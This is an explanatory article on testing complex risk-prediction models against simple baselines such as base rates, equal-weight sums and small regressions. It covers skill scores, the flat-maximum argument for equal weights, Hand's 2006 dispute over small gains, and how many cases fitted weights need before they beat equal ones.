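# Why complex risk models often fail to beat simple baselines, and how to test for it

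## Risk models, baselines and measures of accuracy

A risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a person or case to estimate the likelihood of an outcome. Courts use risk models to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may deteriorate, schools to identify pupils who may drop out, and lenders to price loans according to the chance of default. Some models are simple enough to calculate by hand, while others use hundreds of facts and run on software that few people outside the company selling it can inspect. Since the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly compared simple models with complex ones. The simple models have done far better than most people expect, often predicting almost as accurately as the complex ones and sometimes more accurately.

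Whether that is true of a particular system is an empirical question. Answering it takes some care, because "predicts well" can mean several things and any model looks good when compared with a poor enough alternative.

### From facts to a score to a decision

One of the oldest and simplest risk models dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the method. Burgess picked 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each man 0 or 1 on every factor and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

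Burgess's factors are the model's inputs, which modelers now call features or predictors. The total is the score. A score of four is converted to a probability using the outcomes of earlier men with similar scores (19 out of 25 is 76%). Burgess's sum is a simple model, meaning a rule with few features and a plain form. A complex model has many features or a flexible form, in which the effect of one feature can depend on the values of several others. Examples include neural networks, pipelines in which a language model reads case notes, and tree ensembles, which combine hundreds of branching sets of yes-or-no questions.

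An institution can use the estimate in several ways. It can set a threshold and act on everyone above it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as its running example. A common recommendation is to choose more extensive surgery once ADNEX's estimate reaches 10%. An institution can also rank everyone and work down the list until its resources run out, as a school with forty tutoring places might. Only the order matters then, so it makes no difference whether the top pupil's risk is 30% or 60%. Or the institution can give the estimate to an official as advice. American judges receive scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, in this way, and *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) traces the controversy over COMPAS to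 assumptions hidden behind the score.

### Baselines, in order of effort

A figure for accuracy means little until one knows what a cheaper method would have achieved on the same cases. That cheaper method is the baseline. Suppose a school district wants to know which pupils will be chronically absent next year, in the sense of missing at least a tenth of school days. Before buying anything it could try the following, roughly in order of effort:

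1. **The base rate.** If 10% of pupils were chronically absent in past years, give every pupil a risk of 10%. Where the answer has to be yes or no, predict the commoner answer, or "majority class", for everyone.
2. **The last observed value.** Predict that the pupils who were chronically absent this year will be so again, and that the others will not.
3. **One feature.** Find the single feature that predicts best, perhaps the number of days missed in September, and use nothing else.
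4. **The rule already in use.** Perhaps counsellors already telephone the parents of anyone who fails two courses. Nobody has to invent this rule, but somebody has to dig out the records to see how well it works.
5. **An equal-weight sum.** Take a handful of features, put them on a common scale, turn them so that a higher value always means more risk, and add them up.
6. **A small logistic regression.** Take the same handful, but fit the weight of each feature to past cases, and convert the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

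The base rate, the last value and the single feature are trivial baselines because they need almost no modelling. The equal-weight sum and the small regression are simple models.

The list is in order of effort, which may not be the order of accuracy, so a tester has to run several of these baselines to see which does best. The choice of baseline can greatly change how large an improvement appears, as the error rates that Hand (2006) collected in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* show. On a well-known diabetes data set, putting everyone in the majority class gets 35.0% of cases wrong. Linear discriminant analysis, a weighted sum and one of the oldest classification methods, gets 22.1% wrong, and the best method Hand could find in the literature gets 19.8% wrong. The best method is therefore 15 percentage points better than the majority class but only a little over 2 points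 better than the weighted sum. Both figures are correct, but a vendor has every reason to quote the larger one.

Unaided human judgement is not on the list and needs separate treatment, as much of the research on this subject began with it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, on whether a clinician or a formula predicts better when both have the same data and only a few outcomes are possible. Burgess had already made such a comparison on 1,000 men who came before the parole board. According to Recht, two prison psychiatrists marked each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Their "unlikely" verdicts were right 85% and 80% of the time, and their "likely" verdicts 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's sum, with a cutoff of ten favourable factors, was right 86% of the time for "unlikely" and 51% for "likely", and it classified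 every man.

Suppose a company shows that its neural network also beats psychiatrists. That is useful to know if psychiatrists are the alternative, but it isn't evidence that the network beats the sum of zeros and ones, or that its complexity contributed anything. The company would need to test the network against the sum separately.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

Every measure of performance depends on which cases go into it. A flexible enough model can reproduce chance patterns in the data used to develop it, so a fair test is out-of-sample, meaning that it uses cases that played no part in building or choosing the model. People often forget that choosing counts too. If 1,000 models answer at random on the same 100 yes-or-no cases, the luckiest will get about 66 right, and a developer who picks that model and reports its 66% accuracy has measured luck. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues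 (2026) trained thousands of models for each of 484 life outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, and guarded against this problem by training, choosing and evaluating the models on separate data. For anyone buying a model from elsewhere, it also matters whether the validation was internal or external. Internal validation uses other people from the population that supplied the development data, whereas external validation uses people from a different place, period or setting.

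Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, gives the example of a made-up year in which 304 of 365 rain forecasts are correct, an accuracy of 83%.

When an outcome is uncommon, a useless prediction can be as accurate as a useful one. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have the outcome. Predicting "no" for everyone is right 900 times, so it is 90% accurate, but it finds none of the 100. A model that flags 120 people, 60 of them correctly, finds 60 of the 100 and raises 60 false alarms. It correctly predicts "no" for another 840 people, so its accuracy is (60 + 840) / 1,000, which is also 90%.

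Other measures use the estimated probabilities directly. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women from outside the development data, the AUC was 0.91, meaning that in 91 of every 100 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, the malignant one had the higher estimate. AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change it, even though no woman would then come near the 10% threshold for extensive surgery.

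AUC does not measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a risk of 20%, about 20% go on to have the outcome. ADNEX underestimated risk overall, since its estimates for the 894 women added up to about 353 malignant tumours and there were 434, or 23% more. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The correction put more women above the threshold, so the model caught more of the cancers but also raised more false alarms. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, so it fell because the added false alarms outnumbered the added cancers caught.

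The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and what happened, coded as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If 10% of people have the outcome and everyone gets an estimate of 10%, the Brier score is $0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09$. A score of 0.08 is therefore only slightly better than giving everyone the base rate, although it sounds excellent. If half of people have the outcome, giving everyone the base rate scores 0.25, and 0.08 would be a very good result.

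$R^2$ removes this difficulty by building the comparison in:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened to person $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. An $R^2$ of 0.05 means that the model's squared error is 95% of the error from predicting the average for everyone. On new cases $R^2$ can fall below zero, meaning the average would have been the better prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, the same calculation gives the scaled Brier score. If the model's Brier score is 0.08 and predicting the base rate for everyone scores 0.09, the scaled score is 0.11.

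### Skill, and where the idea came from

In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts, and he later reported that his forecasts were nearly always right. Over 2,803 forecasts, he was right 96.6% of the time. Within two months of his report, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

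Finley's forecasts still gave real information about a rare and dangerous event. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of the others, yet accuracy ranked them below a forecast that contained no information. Gilbert proposed subtracting the successes expected by chance. Finley had forecast 100 tornadoes, and 51 occurred. Placing 100 forecasts at random would have hit about two of them, while Finley hit 28. Gilbert attributed the difference to "skill in inference". In 1889 another meteorologist, H. H. Clayton, set a harder standard than chance. He reasoned that people know their local climate, so forecasts become valuable only when they do better than a statement of familiar climatic facts.

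Meteorologists have since settled on two usual references. Persistence is the forecast that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Climatology is the forecast that it will match the historical average for the date. In the terms of the school example, these are the last observed value and the base rate. Skill is how much better a model predicts than a stated baseline of this kind on the same cases. As *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it, a skill score gives the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

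$$\text{skill score} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect} - \text{baseline}}$$

In the made-up year of rain forecasts, 260 of the 365 days were dry, so forecasting "no rain" every day would have been 71% accurate. The forecasts were 83% accurate, which is 44 more correct days out of a possible 105, or a skill score of 0.42. $R^2$ has the same form, with the average as its baseline. Cantrell and colleagues use a simpler version, subtracting the baseline's $R^2$ from the model's.

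A forecast gets a higher skill score when it is compared with a less accurate baseline. The standard for checking long-range forecasts on the website of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, prescribes climatology as the reference for single-value forecasts. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference in skill scores*, thought that common practice was too lenient. Forecasters generally agreed that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, and they had known for some thirty years that a weighted blend of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, but few had adopted it. Murphy expected many operational forecasts to show less skill when measured against the blend.

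A complex risk model should therefore be judged by how much it improves on the best simple alternative, on new cases, for the decision at hand. The alternative should be the best one because of Murphy's point about lenient references. The decision matters because an accurate forecast can still be useless. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The decision also determines how much weight each kind of error should get. A surgeon who acts on a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each one that a patient needed, and a measure called net benefit builds this ratio into the comparison. The school with forty tutoring places can compare models more simply. If a neural network and an equal-weight sum pick the same forty pupils, the network has not helped the school,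 even if its AUC across the whole district is much higher. If they pick different pupils, the school can count how many on each list went on to be chronically absent without help.

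## Why exact weights and extra predictors add little

A school that compares an elaborate model with an equal-weight sum may find that both pick nearly the same forty pupils. This can happen because the developer had too few past cases to estimate the elaborate model's weights well. But much of the similarity would remain even if the developer had unlimited data and knew the best weights exactly. Different weighted sums of the same features tend to give similar results, so exact weights gain little over rough ones. Features that predict the same outcome also tend to carry overlapping information, so each new one adds less.

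### Two weightings of the same features

Two officials can disagree about which of two features matters more and still give people similar scores. Suppose the features, X and Y, are uncorrelated and have been standardised (by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives each an average of 0 and a variance of 1). If one official scores people by X + 2Y and the other by 2X + Y, their scores correlate at 0.80, an example given by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores always rise and fall in step, and 0 that they have no linear relation. The covariance of the two scores is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the variance of each is 1² + 2² = 5, so the correlation is 4/5, or 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.93. The equal-weight sum X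 + Y lies between the two officials' scores and correlates at 0.95 with each of them even when X and Y are uncorrelated.

Those are correlations between scores, but a buyer cares how well a score predicts the outcome. The errors of the best weighted sum are uncorrelated with its features, since otherwise changing a weight would reduce them. So if you take another weighted sum of the same features, its correlation with the outcome is the best sum's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the correlation between the two sums. If the best sum correlates with the outcome at 0.50 and the other sum correlates with the best sum at 0.95, the other sum correlates with the outcome at 0.475. Its $R^2$ is 0.226 instead of 0.25.

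Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", a term from von Winterfeldt and Edwards. Small changes from the best weights barely reduce accuracy. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, shows why with a single standardised feature whose best weight is 0.9. The share of the outcome's variance lost is the square of the error in the weight, so a weight of 0.8 or 1.0 loses only 1%, and an error twice as large loses 4%.

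*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) makes the stronger claim that weights are irrelevant when an institution works down a ranked list, because the order of people hardly changes. That goes too far. Suppose 400 pupils compete for the forty tutoring places, and two bell-shaped scores with different weights correlate at 0.95. The two top-forty lists will share about 31 names. The nine or so pupils on each list who are missing from the other are mostly close to the cutoff on both scores, so the school's results will differ little, but the choice of weights determines whether those pupils get tutoring.

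### A floor for any set of weights

With more than two features, checking every possible weighting is hopeless, but Hand derives a floor that covers all of them at once, provided no weight is negative. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ be standardised features and let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between $x_i$ and $x_j$. Let $w$ be any weighted sum of them, with weights $w_j$ that are zero or more and add up to 1, and let $v$ be the equal-weight sum, in which every weight is $1/d$. The covariance of the two is

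$$\operatorname{cov}(v, w) = \sum_j w_j \left( \frac{1}{d} \sum_i r_{ij} \right)$$

The expression in brackets is the average of row $j$ of the correlation matrix, the table of every feature's correlation with itself and with every other feature. The covariance is therefore a weighted average of these row averages, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Neither standard deviation here can exceed 1, because an average of standardised features never varies more than a single one does. Dividing a covariance that isn't negative by numbers no greater than 1 cannot make it smaller. So, as long as no row average is negative,

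$$\operatorname{corr}(v, w) \ge \min_j \frac{1}{d} \sum_i r_{ij}$$

Suppose three features correlate with each other at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The rows of their correlation matrix average 0.70, 0.67 and 0.63, so the equal-weight sum correlates at 0.63 or more with any weighting that has no negative weights, including one that puts all the weight on a single feature. Hand's last step replaces the standard deviation of the equal-weight sum with 1, and keeping its actual value of 0.82 raises this floor to 0.78. For two uncorrelated features, the same refinement raises the floor from 0.50 to 0.71. The psychologist Gary McClelland (1978) derives the same figure another way in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. Weightings that spread the weight more evenly have correlations with the equal-weight sum well above these floors.

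### Where equal weights fail

Before adding features together, a modeler has to make sure that a higher value of each one predicts a higher value of the outcome. Wainer advises discarding any feature whose direction is unknown. The features also need a common scale. Dawes gives the example of admission test scores, which ran from about 500 to 800 for serious applicants, and college grade averages, which ran from 3.0 to 4.0. If the raw numbers are added together, the grades hardly affect the total.

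Dawes's third requirement is that the relationships be "conditionally monotone", meaning that, after suitable coding, a higher value on each feature predicts a higher value of the outcome whatever the values of the other features. The relationships need not be linear. Body temperature in degrees does not meet this requirement as a predictor of death in hospital, because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous, but distance from normal temperature would. Recoding features one at a time does not help when one feature reverses the effect of another, as when a drug helps patients with one gene variant and harms the rest. No weighted sum of the drug and the gene can capture that. Dawes thinks people are good at choosing and coding features but bad at combining them.

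Strong negative correlations between features are especially damaging to equal weights. Suppose a lender's best possible formula for default gives debt three times the weight of low income. Both raise the risk, so the lender standardises them and adds them with equal weights. But in this population people with high incomes borrow more, so debt and low income correlate at −0.8, and the two terms nearly cancel for most applicants. The equal-weight sum correlates at only 0.55 with the best formula and keeps 31% of the variance that the formula explains. Debt alone would correlate with the formula at 0.96.

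The correlation between equal weights and the best weights depends on both the ratio of the best weights and the correlation between the two features:

| Best weights | Features correlate at 0.5 | Uncorrelated | Features correlate at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The lender's case also shows that "the right direction" for a feature can be ambiguous. Low income on its own goes with fewer defaults here, because people with low incomes tend to have little debt. A lender who took each feature's direction from its own correlation with default would therefore treat high income as a risk and add it to debt. That sum correlates with the best formula at 0.83, although it gives income the opposite sign.

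McClelland argues that negative correlations are normal among the options people have to choose between, because the choice is obvious when one option is best on every feature. When the Denver police were choosing ammunition, stopping power and low risk of injury correlated at −0.98 across the available bullets. Test scores and grades correlate positively among all applicants to a graduate school, but the applicants a committee finds hard to decide on are high on one and low on the other. With a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, McClelland finds that equal weights capture only about 12% of the variance in the true evaluations. At that correlation, using the more important feature alone is better than equal weights when its true weight exceeds 0.58. Hogarth and Karelaia have since derived general conditions under which a single feature, equal weights or regression can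 be expected to choose best between two options.

Most of McClelland's cases are choices between options rather than predictions about people, but the warning also applies to some risk models. If officials settle the obvious cases first and send only the borderline ones to the model, the people it scores will tend to be high on one feature and low on another, so the correlations that matter are those among the people scored.

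### From Wilks to Wainer, with corrections

The idea goes back at least to Wilks (1938), *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, which considered how to combine scores when there is no outcome to fit them to. According to Wainer, Wilks proved that, under fairly general conditions, virtually any weighting of enough positively correlated features gives the same prediction. In 1975 Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth showed that equal weights were a reasonable choice among these weightings and derived a lower bound on their agreement with the others. They still favoured fitted weights when a large sample showed statistically significant differences between the weights.

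Wainer disagreed with them on that last point, arguing that even someone who knew the true weights for the whole population would lose little by ignoring those weights. His "equal weights theorem" applies to $k$ uncorrelated, standardised features whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to Wainer, replacing every weight with 0.5 then gives an expected loss of less than $k/96$ of the outcome's variance.

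Wainer's figure is too low by a factor of two. For each feature, the loss is the squared distance between its best weight and 0.5. Over an interval of width 0.5, the average squared distance from the middle is $0.5^2/12$, or 1/48. Wainer integrated the squared distance over the interval but did not divide by the interval's length. A 1977 Dutch discussion paper, *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*, gives the corrected $k/48$ in a footnote. A year later, McClelland still quoted a loss of 2.1% for two features, where the corrected figure is 4.2%.

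The Dutch paper also tested equal weights on real records, predicting the type of secondary school that pupils reached from two or three measures such as attainment and intelligence tests. The loss from equal weights was usually small, though in two of the regressions it exceeded 6%, the corrected expectation for three features. Rounding the fitted weights to two decimals caused practically no loss. Rounding to one decimal often caused too much, because it turned small weights into zeros and so dropped those features. Some of them varied over a wide range, so a weight below 0.05 could still matter a good deal.

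Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, credits a 1978 paper by Laughlin with correcting Wainer's theorem, then raises a more serious problem. The theorem is stated for any number of features, but its assumptions can hold for at most three. Uncorrelated features with weights around 0.5 each explain about a quarter of the outcome's variance, and together they cannot explain more than 100%. With three features, the theorem applies only to outcomes that are about 80% predictable.

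Rozeboom's correction measures how unequal the weights are relative to their average. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, equal weights explain $1/(1 + c^2)$ of the variance that the best weights explain. If the best weights are spread evenly from half their average to one and a half times their average, $c^2$ is 1/12 and this share is 12/13, or 92%, however many features there are. If they are spread evenly from zero to twice their average, the share falls to 75%. Positive correlations among the features usually raise the share. With twenty features that correlate at 0.2 on average, and $c^2$ as high as 0.5, Rozeboom's approximation gives an expected share of over 92%.

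"Expected" refers to weights drawn at random, and equal weights can do worse when the real weights follow a pattern. Suppose the features fall into two groups of equal size, one about health and one about schooling. The groups are unrelated to each other, the features within each group correlate equally strongly, and the outcome depends only on health. The equal-weight sum then keeps just half of the explainable variance, and adding more features of both kinds doesn't help. Rozeboom accordingly found little reason to prefer equal weights in general. He was willing to defend the conclusion that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort". This is much weaker than Wainer's claim that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights, but it is better argued. Equal weights are still a sensible baseline, because they fail under conditions that a tester can look for.

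### Why each new feature adds less

A developer who accepts all this may still hope to win by adding features, but there the overlap between features gets in the way. Hand illustrates this with a symmetrical case in which $d$ standardised features each correlate $\tau$ with the outcome and $\rho$ with one another. Because the features are interchangeable, the best weights are equal. Their sum has a covariance of $d\tau$ with the outcome and a variance of $d(1 + (d-1)\rho)$. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the share of the outcome's variance that the features explain, and what remains unexplained is

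$$V(d) = 1 - \frac{d\tau^2}{1 + (d-1)\rho}$$

With both correlations at 0.5, the numbers are as follows:

| Number of features | Unexplained variance | Reduction from the last feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.005 |
| No limit | 0.500 | – |

The tenth feature alone would predict as well as the first, but it adds only a fiftieth as much because the other nine already carry most of its information about the outcome. As $d$ grows, the explained share rises toward a ceiling of $\tau^2/\rho$, which is 0.5 here. The first feature explains $\tau^2$, a fraction $\rho$ of that ceiling, so if the features correlate with each other at 0.9, one feature reaches 90% of the ceiling. If they are uncorrelated, each feature adds as much as the first, and four features that each correlate 0.5 with the outcome predict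 it perfectly.

A developer with three overlapping features should look for a different kind of information. A fourth feature like the others reduces unexplained variance from 0.625 to 0.600, while one that correlates just as well with the outcome but not at all with the first three would reduce it to 0.375. Hand likewise argues in his reply to critics that well-chosen new variables are likely to improve a classifier more than switching methods would.

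Gains usually decline faster in real problems than in the symmetrical case, since features differ in quality and modellers tend to pick the best ones first. Each gain also leaves less error for later improvements to remove, whether or not the features are correlated. Suppose predicting the more common outcome for everyone gets 30% of cases wrong, and one feature reduces that to 12%. All later improvements together can remove at most 12 points, which is less than the 18 that the first feature removed. Some of the remaining error is irreducible because people with identical features can have different outcomes. If this irreducible error is 8%, later improvements can remove only 4 points.

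Hand finds the same pattern when the number of features stays fixed and the model becomes more flexible. He took 208 sonar echoes, each described by 60 measurements, and trained neural networks of increasing size on half of them to tell metal from rock. On the other half, going from no model to the smallest network reduced errors far more than any later increase in size. Classification trees showed the same pattern as their number of branches grew.

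### The 2006 dispute over small gains

*Statistical Science* published Hand's paper with comments from other statisticians, two of whom disputed these arguments. In *Comment* (2006), Robert Stine of the University of Pennsylvania objected that invented examples can support any conclusion. To illustrate this, he constructed four features that each explain 3% of an outcome's variance alone. The best two together explain 11%, three explain 24%, and all four explain 100%, so each added feature increases the explained variance by more than the one before.

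The example works because some of Stine's features correlate negatively with each other, at about −0.45. Each contains a little signal and a lot of noise, and the noise cancels once all four are present. Hand accepted that such exceptions to diminishing returns exist, but maintained that experience with real data mostly runs the other way. The example also gives only limited support to complex models, because the plain sum of the four features predicts the outcome perfectly, even though negative correlations ruined the equal-weight sum in the lender's case. It does show that a modeller who adds one feature at a time, and stops when the gains look small, can miss this kind of structure. Stine worried more generally that people who look only for simple models will find only simple models. In his work with Dean Foster on predicting bankruptcy, a regression that left out interactions between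 features did much worse.

In *Comment*, Jerome Friedman of Stanford (2006) agreed with most of Hand's premises but rejected his conclusion. He pointed out that diminishing returns from overlapping features affect every method, and so give no reason to prefer the old ones. This seems right, because the formula is an argument against adding more features of the same kind and has no bearing on which method should combine them. Friedman also thought error rates were too insensitive a measure for comparing methods. A model classifies a case correctly as long as it puts the probability on the right side of a threshold, so a flexible model can estimate probabilities much better than a simple one and still make almost as many errors. The flexible model's advantage may be larger where an institution uses the ranking or the probabilities themselves.

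They disagreed most sharply over how to describe the same numbers. On a data set called Segmentation, predicting the most common class gets 76.0% of cases wrong, linear discriminant analysis 8.3%, and the best published method 1.4%. Hand calculated that linear discriminant analysis achieves 91% of the best method's improvement over predicting the most common class. Friedman calculated that it makes nearly six times as many errors as the best method. If a program that reads postal codes makes twice as many mistakes, he wrote, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail, and he had never seen a problem where costs followed Hand's measure. Stine thought the reduction from 8.3% to 1.4% might be worth a lot of money.

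Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, compares the two views to a glass half empty and half full. He concedes that the ratio of errors may be the sensible measure for postal codes and that small improvements can matter in medical screening. On the numbers alone, Friedman and Stine have the stronger argument. If all errors are equally serious, methods should be compared by the number of errors they avoid, and on Segmentation the best method avoids about 69 errors per 1,000 cases. The share of the possible improvement makes this gain look small because it compares the gain with a baseline nobody would use. The ratio of errors can make a gain look too large, since a tenfold reduction from 0.1% to 0.01% avoids fewer than one error per 1,000 cases.

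The last two figures are Hand's, and he uses them to make a point that calculations on a fixed data set leave out. He supposes that postal codes stay much the same from year to year, but in credit scoring and fraud detection, the people a model scores keep changing. There he would put little trust in even a tenfold reduction from such a low starting error rate, because a slight shift in who applies could change the error rate by more than the whole gain.

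## Why added features and flexibility can make predictions worse

The best weights for a model's features are unknown, so a developer has to estimate them from data on past pupils before a school can apply them to future ones. Errors in the estimates make predictions less accurate, and this loss of accuracy grows with the number of weights. Collecting more past cases reduces the loss, but it doesn't fix errors caused by wrong records or by differences between past and future pupils.

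### Irreducible error, bias and variance

Suppose a developer could draw a fresh sample of past cases again and again, fit the same kind of model to each sample, and predict the outcome of one particular person every time. The predictions would scatter. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard formula that splits the expected squared error of such predictions into three parts:

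$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat f(x))^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true average outcome among people with features $x$, and $\hat f(x)$ is the model's prediction for them. $\sigma^2$ is the irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect model. The middle term is the squared bias, where bias is the gap between $f(x)$ and the average prediction across training samples. A model is biased when it has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction varies from one training sample to another.

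Adding features or flexibility usually lowers bias and raises variance. Equal weights are biased but do not vary from sample to sample, because they aren't estimated from the data (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, 2019). Ordinary least-squares regression picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the development cases. The psychologist Edward Cureton objected in 1951 that "it fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data", and expected equal weights to do better in a second sample.

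### What each extra weight costs

For linear regression the variance term has a simple approximate size. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, each fitted weight misses its true value by an amount whose variance is about $\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of development cases. A prediction adds up the errors from all $p$ weights, so the average cost of estimating them is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}$$

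Correlated features make the individual weights less certain, but the total stays about the same because the errors in overlapping weights largely offset each other.

A feature therefore improves predictions only if the extra variance it truly explains, beyond what the other features explain, is greater than the error added by estimating its weight, $\sigma^2/n$. A feature can be a real cause of the outcome and still fail this test. Shmueli, crediting Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), gives a general version of the test for leaving out several relevant features at once. Leaving them out is more likely to help when the outcome is noisy, the sample is small, the true weights of the omitted features are small, or those features overlap heavily with the remaining ones.

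Each added feature requires estimating another weight, and the error this introduces can exceed the shrinking gains from overlapping features. When every feature correlates 0.5 with the outcome and with the others, the tenth reduces unexplained variance by only about 0.5% of the outcome's total variance. A developer needs somewhat more than 100 cases before that gain exceeds the added estimation error. For the twentieth feature, it takes more than 400.

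### Twenty features and 200 pupils

Suppose a school wants to predict how many days each pupil will miss next year, and has 20 features. The best possible weighted sum of them would explain 15% of the variance, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.85 if the outcome has a variance of 1. An equal-weight sum correlates at 0.9 with this best sum, so it explains 0.9² × 15%, or 12.15%. The difference of 2.85 percentage points is due to bias.

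With records for 200 past pupils, estimation error reduces the variance that a fitted regression explains by about 0.85 × 20 / 200 = 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. The regression then explains only 6.5% of the variance among new pupils, slightly more than half of what the equal-weight sum explains. It predicts better than the equal-weight sum once its estimation error falls below 2.85 points, which requires records for about 600 pupils.

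| Past pupils | Points lost to estimation error | Variance the regression explains in new pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.0 | −2.0% |
| 200 | 8.5 | 6.5% |
| 400 | 4.3 | 10.8% |
| 600 | 2.8 | 12.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 14.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 14.8% |

With 100 pupils, the school would do better to predict the average for everyone.

These figures are approximate. For features with bell-shaped distributions, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the exact loss as $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$, which raises the loss at 200 pupils to 9.5 points and moves the crossover to about 620 pupils. But an equal-weight sum also loses about 0.4 points at 200 pupils, because its scale has to be estimated before it can predict days of absence.

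The regression also does better if the school only wants a ranking. Part of its error comes from predictions that are too spread out, with the highest too high and the lowest too low, which doesn't affect their order. The squared correlation between its predictions and the outcome is about 9.6% at 200 pupils, and by that measure the regression overtakes equal weights at about 480 pupils.

### How many cases are enough

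Dawes advised having 15 or 20 cases per feature before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones. For the school that would mean 300 to 400 pupils, which is too few in this example. But Dawes also noted that the answer depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the features correlate. The arithmetic of the school example shows how. If the best weighted sum explains a share $R^2$ of the variance, and equal weights correlate at $r$ with that best sum, the crossover comes at about

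$$\frac{n}{p} = \frac{1-R^2}{R^2(1-r^2)}$$

cases per feature. The table gives the result for several values.

| Variance the best sum explains | r = 0.95 | r = 0.90 | r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 195 | 100 | 53 |
| 15% | 58 | 30 | 16 |
| 30% | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 3 |

A single rule of thumb can't cover a range from 3 to 195, which may explain why researchers have disagreed so much. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew samples from large real and synthetic data sets, derived weights from each sample, and used them to predict the whole set. They advised against using regression weights with fewer than 100 cases per feature unless error is likely to be extremely small by social science standards, as quoted in Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"*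 (2018), a statistics blog post. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partly replicated the simulations with parameters restricted to a range plausible for the social sciences, and concluded that researchers should abandon ordinary regression only in the very rare case that they have strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters are related.

The simulations reviewed in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020) mostly agree that regression compares better with equal weights as samples grow. In samples of 20, Claudy (1972) found that equal weights predicted best in 16 of 18 artificial populations. Schmidt (1971) found that regression needed at least 200 cases to predict better than equal weights. In Ayres's own simulations, regression did better with larger samples and when the features differed more in how well they predicted the outcome.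 *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform* (Davis-Stober, 2011) derives mathematically which true weights favour a given set of fixed weights over regression. Developers don't know the true weights, so they can't use this result to choose a method. The practical course is to test both methods on cases that neither has used.

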